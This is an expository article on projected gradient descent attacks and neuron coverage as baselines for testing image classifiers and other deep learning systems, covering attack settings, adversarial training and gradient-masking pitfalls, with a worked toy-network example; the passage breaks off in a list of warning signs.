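# Projected gradient descent and neuron coverage as baselines for finding adversarial failures in deep learning systems

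## Adversarial failures and two ways to look for them

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and neuron coverage are techniques for testing deep learning systems, meaning software that relies on neural networks to recognise images, steer cars, flag malicious files and so on. PGD is an attack that starts from an input the network handles correctly and searches for a slightly altered version that the network gets wrong. Neuron coverage measures the share of a network's internal units that a set of test inputs has switched on. Both became testing tools for neural networks in 2017. People who propose a new testing method often compare it with one or both to show that it beats something simple and well known.

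People have fooled spam filters with doctored e-mails since at least 2004, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that surprisingly small changes could fool image classifiers. AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled every altered photograph in their illustration an ostrich, although a person could hardly see the changes. Random noise was far less effective than deliberately chosen changes. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the images hardly readable still left about half of the answers right, while chosen changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the harmful inputs lie in small pockets that random sampling around an image seldom hits, so finding them takes a directed search.

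Adversarial failures persist even in networks trained to resist them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for a set of such classifiers on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. One of the better classifiers labelled 79.1% of the original photographs correctly, but 55.6% after PGD shifted each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range.

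### A network small enough to check by hand

A classifier assigns each input one label, or class, from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which calculates new numbers from those produced by the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total, z. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

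Real networks have thousands or millions of neurons. The following one has three, and two inputs, x1 and x2, that each lie between 0 and 1:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − 0.45)
- h2 = max(0, 0.45 − x1)
- h3 = max(0, x2 − 0.4)
- m = 0.15 + 2·h1 + 2·h2 − h3

The output is class A if the margin m is above 0, and class B otherwise. The input (0.5, 0.5) has true class A. It gives h1 = 0.05, h2 = 0 and h3 = 0.1, so m = 0.15 + 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.15, and the output is correctly A.

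Because this network has only two inputs, a square plot can show its whole behaviour. Class B fills a V-shaped wedge that opens upwards, with its tip at (0.45, 0.55), and everything else is class A. The input (0.5, 0.5) lies just outside the wedge, below and to the right of the tip. An image classifier with 100,000 inputs can't be plotted this way, so testers need other ways to find the inputs it gets wrong.

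The most useful of those means is the gradient. Training a network requires a loss, a number that is low when the network favours the correct class and high otherwise. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, but for the toy network and an input of true class A, −m is enough, since it rises as the margin shrinks. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list of slopes, one for each input value. Each slope is the rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly and the others stay fixed. At (0.5, 0.5), raising x1 by 0.01 raises h1 by 0.01 and m by 0.02, so the loss falls by 0.02 and the slope is −2. Raising x2 by 0.01 lowers m by 0.01, so the slope is +1. The gradient is therefore (−2, 1), and the loss rises if x1 decreases slightly and x2 increases slightly. These slopes hold only near the current input. Once x1 drops below 0.45, h1 stops changing, h2 starts to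 change, and the slope for x1 flips from −2 to +2.

Back-propagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, also computes the gradients used in testing. Testing varies the inputs while the weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training.

The gradient also helps to explain how a change too small to see can flip a network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) illustrated this with a single weighted sum. If the sum has n input values and weights of average size w, shifting every value by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum raises it by ε·w·n. With 100,000 values, an average weight size of 0.01 and shifts of 0.004, the sum rises by 4. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up inside them in the same way. Their fast gradient sign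 method (FGSM), which moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, fooled a range of networks in a single step.

### Deciding that an output is wrong

Every software test has four parts, according to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026): an input, the program, the output, and a test oracle, which is the rule that decides whether the output is wrong. In the paper's example, a function that checks for leap years returns "false" for 1900. This is correct because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if 400 also divides them, but someone has to know that to judge the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a ground-truth oracle as one that always gives the right verdict, and adds that nobody has one except in trivial cases.

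Image classifiers are hard to test because no formula settles whether a picture shows a panda, and paying people to look at every picture a testing tool produces soon becomes expensive. In adversarial testing, the tester starts from a seed input that has a known label and that the network already handles correctly, then changes it so little that the label should stay the same. The tester can then use the seed's label for the altered input. In the context of training, Goodfellow and colleagues described this approach as "a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

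"So little" needs a number. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change made to any single input value:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = max(|x′₁ − x₁|, …, |x′ₙ − xₙ|)

Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.47, 0.58) changes one value by 0.03 and the other by 0.08, so the ℓ∞ distance is 0.08, the larger of the two. This measure does not limit how many values change, so an attack may alter every pixel of an image as long as each change is small. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change to a seed input that the test allows.

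An adversarial failure, which most papers call an adversarial example, is a wrong output on an input changed so little that the right answer should stay the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the definition that testers use in practice. For a classifier f and a correctly classified seed x, an adversarial example is an input x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. These conditions don't include the true label of x′, because they rely on a separately stated assumption that every change within the budget ε preserves it. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) instead requires an unchanged true label in the definition itself, which is more accurate but much harder to check. It also notes that the network must classify the seed correctly, because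 otherwise a change of zero would count as a successful attack.

The assumption is hard to dispute for very small budgets. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier should not respond to differences below that precision. But common budgets are larger. A standard choice for small colour photographs is 8/255, and researchers have used 0.3 or even 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

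Tramèr and colleagues tested the assumption on MNIST by altering digits so that people would read them differently. An automated procedure succeeded for 21% of images at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4, while alterations made by hand succeeded for 88% at ε = 0.4. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the original label on 87% of test digits under any change within 0.4. It agreed with human readers on 12% of the handmade images, because it kept the original label, as guaranteed, even when the alteration had changed the digit.

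Those images show what fits inside a budget, but they are weaker evidence of what an ordinary attack produces, since an attack searches only for a wrong output and need not turn a 3 into a convincing 5. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) provides more direct evidence. It examined the 2,629 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, that its best model got wrong under AutoAttack, a strong battery of attacks. Based on a study with human viewers and GPT-4, it judged 727 of them, more than a quarter, invalid because the altered image no longer fit its old label. The model was unusually robust, and fooling such a model may take changes that also mislead people, so the share for an ordinary classifier is probably lower. In an anecdote from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*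 (2025), a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes agreed with the attacked model that a house was a road and a sea was a mountain. Both images were within 8/255 of the originals. Two pictures are little evidence of how often this happens, but they show that staying within 8/255 does not guarantee that people will still see the original class.

Any testing method that copies labels from seeds can therefore count some reasonable outputs as adversarial failures. The risk grows with ε.

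### A search and a score

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a seed x with label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the change δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, that maximises the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). They applied PGD, an established optimisation method, to this problem. PGD repeatedly steps towards higher loss and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. FGSM is its one-step form. They proposed PGD as a reference attack, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still calls it the standard one for ℓ∞ robustness.

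A PGD run either finds an altered input on which the network errs, which anyone can inspect and run again, or finds nothing for that seed. Every input it finds lies within ε of the seed, so PGD doesn't help find errors on inputs that resemble none of the seeds.

Neuron coverage adapts an idea from software engineering. Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or paths that a set of tests executes. If a faulty line runs only when the input equals one particular value, tests that don't include that value cannot reveal the fault. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) wanted a similar measure for neural networks and found code coverage useless. In most of the systems they tried, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code, because a network runs the same arithmetic on every input and only the numbers differ. The same input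 activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Pei and colleagues measured test coverage by counting neurons instead of lines of code. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one input in the test set. To show why this might matter, they imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. Ordinary test pictures rarely activate both. If the network mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, testing won't reveal the mistake unless the test set includes such a picture.

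The analogy with code coverage is loose. A test can skip lines of code, but a network computes every neuron on every input, and the tester picks the threshold above which a neuron counts as "activated". Pei and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a neuron with output zero has no influence on the neurons after it, much like a line that never ran. The clown example also requires two neurons to be active together, but the score counts each neuron separately, so a picture of a nose and a picture of a red car would cover both without activating them together.

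Neither code coverage nor neuron coverage includes a test oracle, which is a way to tell whether an output is correct. A program can have bugs even when tests cover all its code, and tests can reach high neuron coverage whether a network's outputs are all right or all wrong. Pei and colleagues had to supply an oracle separately, so they ran several networks built for the same task on the same input. If one self-driving system steers left where the others steer right, at least one of them is probably mistaken, but this method misses errors that all of them share. Pei and colleagues also warned that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many errors. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, make the converse point that a test set made up entirely of edge cases may expose many faults while covering little.

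The case for raising coverage thus rests on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to surface. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) identify this assumption as the basis of the field in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, their review of 89 papers. It is an empirical claim that could hold for some networks and fail for others.

The toy network shows how much the two baselines can differ. With a threshold of 0, the seed (0.5, 0.5) activates h1 and h3. A second input, (0.3, 0.5), also of true class A, activates h2, so the pair covers all three neurons. The network classifies both inputs correctly, and the second has a margin of 0.35, larger than the seed's. But the tip of the class B wedge is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 from the seed, and if the true class there is still A, the network has an adversarial failure that neither input reveals.

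## Running the PGD attack

To run PGD, a tester needs the network's weights, a set of seed inputs with known labels, and software that computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The tester also chooses the attack's settings, which affect the result so much that a reported "PGD accuracy" means little without them.

### The norm and the budget

A norm measures the size of a change. Besides ℓ∞, Serban and colleagues describe two norms common in this field. The ℓ2 distance is straight-line distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change slightly. The ℓ0 distance counts how many values changed, however large each change was.

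The norm sets the shape of the region the attack can search. For an input with two features, an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows a square of side 2ε centred on the seed, while an ℓ2 budget allows a circle of radius ε. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a simple formula returns a stray point to either region, so PGD works well with both. A change of 0.03 to a yes-or-no feature has no meaning, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) suggest ℓ0 for inputs made of such features in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

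For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget is only meaningful below ε = 0.5. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture uniformly grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. Some papers give ε on the 0-to-255 scale of stored pixels, where a budget of 8 is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0-to-1 scale.

### One large step

FGSM spends the whole budget at once:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

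Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the sign function replaces each entry of that gradient with +1, −1 or 0.

Using only the sign of each slope and discarding its size is the right choice under an ℓ∞ limit if the loss is linear. Changing an input value then changes the loss by the slope times the change. The limit applies to each value separately, so changing one doesn't reduce how far the others can move, and the loss rises most when every value moves as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases it. Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM this way. For logistic regression, a classifier built on a single weighted sum, the FGSM step is exactly the most damaging change within the limit. Their logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25.

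The loss of a neural network is linear only in patches. In the toy network, the loss is −m, where m is the margin, and its gradient at the seed (0.5, 0.5) is (−2, 1), so the signs are −1 and +1. With ε = 0.2, FGSM moves to (0.3, 0.7). If the gradient had stayed constant, the loss would have risen by 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6 and m would have dropped from 0.15 to −0.45. Instead, h1 switches off at x1 = 0.45 and h2 switches on. FGSM steps over the class B wedge to a point where h2 = 0.15 and h3 = 0.3, so m = 0.15 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.15, the same as at the seed.

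Overshooting may also partly explain the results of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), who attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. FGSM roughly halved a classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, starting at 2/255, but larger budgets up to 32/255 reduced it hardly any further. Taking many small steps instead fooled the classifier more often at budgets below 48/255.

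FGSM is attractive because it needs only one back-propagation per input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) notes that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only attack.

### Many small steps

Kurakin and colleagues called their repeated version the basic iterative method. PGD, as Mądry and colleagues ran it, is nearly the same algorithm with a random starting point, so running both on the same network adds little. For each seed, the procedure is:

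1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each input value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and keep only the signs.
3. Move each value by the step size α in the direction of its sign.
4. Move any value that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Run the network on the result. If the output is wrong, save the input and stop.
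6. Otherwise return to instruction 2, until the planned number of steps is complete. Then restart from a new random point, until the planned number of restarts is complete.

As a formula, the step from point x⁽ᵗ⁾ to the next is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y))]

where Π is the projection. The method climbs the loss even though its name contains "descent", because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

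Under an ℓ∞ limit the projection treats each value separately. If z is the point after the step and x is the seed, the projected value is

Π(z)ᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, 1, max(xᵢ − ε, 0, zᵢ))

The 0 and the 1 keep each value within the range of a real input, and they are easy to forget. The PGD code in the online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, about a dozen lines long, limits the change to ε but does not keep the resulting pixels within the valid range. On handwritten digits, which have black backgrounds, such code can produce pixel values below 0, which ordinary image files cannot store.

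PGD makes the toy network fail in two steps. The run below uses ε = 0.2 and α = 0.1, and starts at the seed instead of a random point to keep the arithmetic short.

| Steps taken | Point | Signs of the gradient | Margin m | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | −, + | 0.15 | A |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.6) | +, + | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.7) | −, + | −0.05 | B |
| 3 | (0.4, 0.7) | +, + | −0.05 | B |

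The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM but half as far, to (0.4, 0.6). PGD then recomputes the gradient. The slope for x1 has changed sign, so the second step increases both x1 and x2. It reaches the wedge at (0.5, 0.7), which is an adversarial failure if the true class there is still A. A real run would stop there, but the table includes a third step to show the projection. That step leads to (0.4, 0.8). Since x2 may not exceed 0.7, the point is projected to (0.4, 0.7).

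### Choosing the settings

**Step size.** If the toy run continued, it would alternate between (0.5, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.7) forever. The highest loss in the allowed region is midway between them, at (0.45, 0.7), where m = −0.15, but steps of 0.1 always skip that point. This doesn't matter here because both points are already failures. But if the constant in the formula for m were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the gradients and the path would be the same, both points would have a margin of +0.05, and the run would miss the failure at (0.45, 0.7). Halving the step after reaching (0.5, 0.7) would find it on the next step.

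Steps can also be too small to reach a failure. A random start may put a value at one edge of the budget when the failure is at the other, a distance of 2ε, so the step size times the number of steps should be at least 2ε. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3, and steps of 2 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their shorter runs could move a value by at most 0.4 out of 0.6 on MNIST, with 40 steps, and 14 out of 16 on CIFAR-10, with 7 steps. This may be one reason longer runs found more failures.

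There is no agreed best step size. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) chose ε/10 for ℓ∞ after comparing several sizes. For ℓ2 it used ε/4 and replaced the gradient's signs with the gradient itself, scaled to length 1. Croce and Hein compared ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. A step size of ε/4 with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, most often did best. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tuned the step size separately for each ε, which is the safest course if there is enough compute.

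**Number of steps.** Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale at each step and ran the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8. They chose this rule so that the perturbation could reach its maximum size, ε, with a manageable amount of computation. Carlini and colleagues, however, report that gradient attacks with ε = 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps of size 1, and recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether the attack finds more adversarial examples. They also argue that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

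But adding steps eventually stops helping. Croce and Hein found that the loss levels off after a few steps unless the step size is extremely small, and that such small steps don't give a better final result. A 1,000-step run can therefore be barely stronger than a 50-step run, so the step count alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength.

PGD may need more than one random start, as the toy network shows. The allowed region is the square in which both inputs lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Wherever x2 is below 0.4, h3 is zero and stays zero under small changes, so the slope for x2 is zero and PGD never moves x2. This area is a quarter of the square, and a run that starts there never finds a failure. From anywhere else in the square, PGD with a step size of 0.1 reaches a failure within four steps. One random start therefore misses the failure a quarter of the time, and five starts all miss it about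 once in a thousand.

*Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports results with and without restarts for a CIFAR-10 network. Lengthening the attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That evaluation covered 1,000 images, so chance could shift the figure by about three percentage points either way, but restarts probably account for most of the drop. Carlini and colleagues note that at least 10 random starts have been effective in earlier work.

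**Loss.** For a single input, cross-entropy equals −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The main alternative is a margin loss, the difference between the network's raw score for the correct class and its highest raw score for any other class. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, prefer the margin because raw scores vary more linearly with the input than probabilities do. The margin also changes sign exactly when the network's answer switches between correct and incorrect, as the toy network's m does.

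Switching the loss adds no computation, and it can matter more than any other setting. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a margin loss. But on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, cross-entropy was slightly stronger, leaving 93.2% after 40 steps compared with 94.0% for a margin-type loss. Trying both is sensible, particularly because cross-entropy gradients can shrink to nothing when a network is very confident.

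**Targeted or untargeted.** The attack described so far is untargeted: it lowers the network's support for the right class and accepts any wrong answer. A targeted attack picks a wrong class t and steps towards lower loss for that class:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π[x⁽ᵗ⁾ − α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, t))]

A targeted attack is useful when one kind of mistake matters more than others. For example, a malware detector that passes a malicious file as harmless is a worse problem than one that flags a harmless file. Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks for another reason. ImageNet has so many similar classes that an untargeted attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another, so they targeted the class that the network considered least likely.

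Trying several targets in turn often finds failures that an untargeted run misses, even though an untargeted attack should be easier in theory, since every targeted success is also an untargeted success. Croce and Hein used a refined version of PGD to compare nine targeted runs per image with five untargeted ones on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The targeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, though it also used nearly twice as many runs. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better.

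*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* checks for a failure at every step of every restart, and counts an input as robust only if it finds none. Checking only the last point can miss failures. For example, if the toy attack starts at (0.54, 0.6), the first step reaches (0.44, 0.7), where m = −0.13 and the output is wrong. The second step reaches (0.54, 0.7), where m = 0.03 and the output is right again, so a two-step run that checked only its final point would miss the failure at the first step.

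Robust accuracy usually covers the whole test set, including inputs that the network misclassified before the attack. The attack success rate on seeds excludes those inputs. If the attack reduces a network's accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, its success rate on the seeds is 41.5/87.3, or about 48%.

Each PGD step takes one forward pass and one backward pass, which together make one gradient evaluation. An attack with N steps and R starts needs at most N × R gradient evaluations per seed. The thousand-restart evaluation above allowed up to 100,000 per image. Stopping at the first failure makes weak networks quick to test, and most of the computing time goes to seeds where the attack finds a failure late or not at all.

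### What Mądry and colleagues claimed for PGD

Mądry and colleagues wanted a single statement of what it means to attack a network and to defend it. They wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack on a single input x with label y, and E is the average over inputs and labels. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights θ to minimize the average worst-case loss. If the worst-case loss on an input is low enough, no attack within the budget can fool the network on that input.

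That guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, which PGD is not mathematically guaranteed to do. The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and PGD may stop at a low one because it climbs along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues tested this on five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 test images. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each image and let every run continue until its loss levelled off. The runs ended at many different points, roughly as far apart as random points in the region would be. But for each image the final losses were close together, with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained to resist attack.

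They conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, would find significantly higher peaks than PGD does. They accepted that isolated higher peaks might exist but thought gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

The experiment tests each image thoroughly, but it covers only ten images. Every run also used the same loss and the same kind of step, so the experiment shows only that PGD's results are consistent with each other. Runs with similar losses can still differ in whether the network answers correctly, which would explain how 1,000 restarts could lower a network's accuracy by several points even if the conjecture is true.

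Theory supports the conjecture only in part. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He et al., 2020) proves that PGD quickly gets close to a local peak of the loss with high probability, for a wide network with one hidden layer, random weights, a squared-error loss and a small ℓ2 budget. A network has random weights only at the start of training, and testers want to test trained networks. A local peak also may not be the highest one.

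The results that made PGD the standard came from two networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist it. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of the original test images correctly. With ε = 0.3, the attacks left the following accuracies:

| Attack on the MNIST network | Gradient evaluations per image, at most | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
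| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on the original images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD, all with ε = 8/255. FGSM lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as the strongest PGD run on CIFAR-10, but only about a third as much on MNIST. How many failures a tester misses by using FGSM instead of PGD therefore depends on the network and the perturbation budget.

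These accuracies were remarkable in 2017 but have since been surpassed. By 2020, the best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's comparison kept 59.53% accuracy at the same perturbation limit, under a stronger set of attacks.

### Adversarial training

The same attack can be used in adversarial training, which replaces or supplements the training inputs with attacked versions so that the network learns to label both correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving equal weight to original and attacked digits. Their MNIST network's error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

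High accuracy under the attack used in training does not show that a network is robust to other attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM images and then tested it with both attacks. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The FGSM result is suspicious even without the PGD result, because the network scored only 90.3% on the original images, and an attack should not make a classifier more accurate. They explain that, at large budgets, FGSM produces such a narrow set of altered images that a network can learn to handle those images without becoming robust to anything else.

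Training with PGD follows the min-max formula directly. The tutorial sets out the loop:

1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

With 7 PGD steps, each update takes eight gradient evaluations instead of one, so training takes about eight times as much compute. Restarts are unnecessary because each image is used many times during training, with a new random start each time. According to the tutorial, a network trained without random starts can learn a loss surface that is nearly flat at the training images but still steep close by.

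Danskin's theorem, which concerns functions defined by an inner maximum, is the justification for the third instruction. Loosely, it lets training treat the worst-case input as fixed while adjusting the weights. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that the theorem's conditions don't strictly hold for their networks, because ReLU makes the loss non-differentiable at some points and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. In known counterexamples, updating the weights this way raises the worst-case loss. Still, the loss on attacked images fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

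PGD training improved accuracy when PGD was also the test. A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training kept 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the same design kept 45.8% after PGD training. PGD training also lowered accuracy on the original images from 95.2% to 87.3%. A narrower network reached only 43.7% under the same attack after PGD training, and very small MNIST networks learned nothing useful from it, giving the same answer for every image.

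Almost any gradient attack breaks an ordinary network at the usual perturbation budgets, so differences between attacks show mainly on adversarially trained networks, which are harder to break. But Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a network with the attack used to train it is likely to overestimate its robustness, as when a PGD-trained network is tested with PGD.

### Why robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound

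True robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test inputs for which the network gives the right answer at every point within the budget. PGD visits only some of those points. If it finds a wrong output, the input is certainly not robust, provided the copied label is right. If it finds none, the input may be robust, or PGD may have missed a failure. Mistakes in the search can only push the measured figure up:

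true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under PGD

The attack success rate is a lower bound for the same reason. Attacking more seeds does not correct for the failures that PGD misses. By contrast, ordinary test accuracy measured on a random sample may be somewhat too high or too low, and a larger sample reduces the error.

Uesato and colleagues define obscurity as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves, both averaged over inputs. A network can score well against an attack because it has few failures or because its failures are hard for that attack to find, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

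Every row of the MNIST table above is therefore a valid upper bound on the same unknown robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. Results from different attacks can also be pooled by counting an input as robust only if it survives them all. Croce and Hein did this with AutoAttack on the networks that Mądry and colleagues released. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10, and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. Most of the CIFAR-10 drop came from a first-order attack, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, which reached 44.75% alone. On MNIST, none of the gradient attacks lowered the original figure, and the drop came from a random search that uses no gradients.

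Attacks cannot establish how far the true robust accuracy lies below the lowest bound they find. That requires a mathematical proof that no failure exists around a given input, which is feasible mainly for networks designed for such proofs. Croce and Hein's comparison includes one such network, trained on MNIST, with a reported robust accuracy of 96.38% at ε = 0.3. Their attacks lowered that to 93.96%, and a proof guarantees at least 93.32%, so the true figure is known to within 0.64 percentage points.

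## Checking whether a PGD result can be trusted

Robust accuracy measured with PGD can exceed true robust accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point or by almost the whole score. Croce and Hein attacked a CIFAR-10 network by Pang and colleagues with a refined version of PGD that maximised cross-entropy, and accuracy stayed at 89.48%, which would have made the network the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on record. The same algorithm with a different loss reduced accuracy to 0.49%.

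### Gradients that lead nowhere

PGD works only if the gradient points towards higher loss. In gradient masking, a network has failures but its gradients do not help to find them. This can arise by accident during training, or because a designer adds a component that blocks or scrambles the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the second kind obfuscated gradients and divide it into shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

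A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because an operation in the network has no useful slope. Suppose the toy network first rounded both inputs to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to an input would then almost never change the output, so every slope would be zero and PGD would never leave its starting point. With the seed (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.2, the failures around (0.5, 0.7) would still exist, but only one random start in sixteen would land on one. This problem is easy to detect because the gradient is all zeros.

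To avoid this problem, Athalye and colleagues run the network unchanged to get its output, but replace the problematic operation with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Rounding returns roughly the number it receives, so the approximation can return its input unchanged, which gives a slope of 1. On the rounded toy network, this restores the gradient signs from the earlier worked example, and PGD again reaches (0.5, 0.7) in two steps.

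Thermometer encoding, a published defence, works much like the rounding. It turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, using an attack they had built for such codes. BPDA reduced that to 30%. In the same experiments and at the same ε, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding, kept 47%, so the defence had made the network easier to fool while raising its reported score.

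Stochastic gradients come from networks that include randomness, for example by switching off random neurons or resizing the image by a random amount. A gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. To detect this, a tester can compute the gradient twice at the same point and compare the signs. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many runs before each step. One defence drops random neurons, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients was enough to reduce its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and its designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as computationally impossible. EOT lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the network erred in all ten runs.

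Vanishing and exploding gradients typically affect networks that contain a loop, such as one that cleans up an image over many rounds before classifying it. Back-propagation multiplies the slopes from all the rounds, so over 100 rounds, a slope of 0.5 per round shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 10³⁰, and a slope of 1.5 enlarges it by a factor of about 10¹⁷. An extremely small or large gradient is therefore a sign of the problem. BPDA often works here too, treating the whole loop as if it returned its input unchanged. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence of this type, from a reported 46% to 9%.

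These examples come from nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, none of which offered a mathematical proof of robustness. Athalye and colleagues found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, with a 45% success rate against it. The seven include a method for detecting attacked images that its inventors had not meant as a defence, so the count slightly overstates how many defences failed. The two methods whose claims held up both used adversarial training.

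### Warning signs

Some attacks should be weaker than PGD because they use less information or have less freedom to move. If one of them finds more failures than PGD does, PGD is not searching well. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- FGSM, with its single step, finds more failures than PGD.
- A black-box attack, which uses no gradients from the tested network, finds more failures than PGD.
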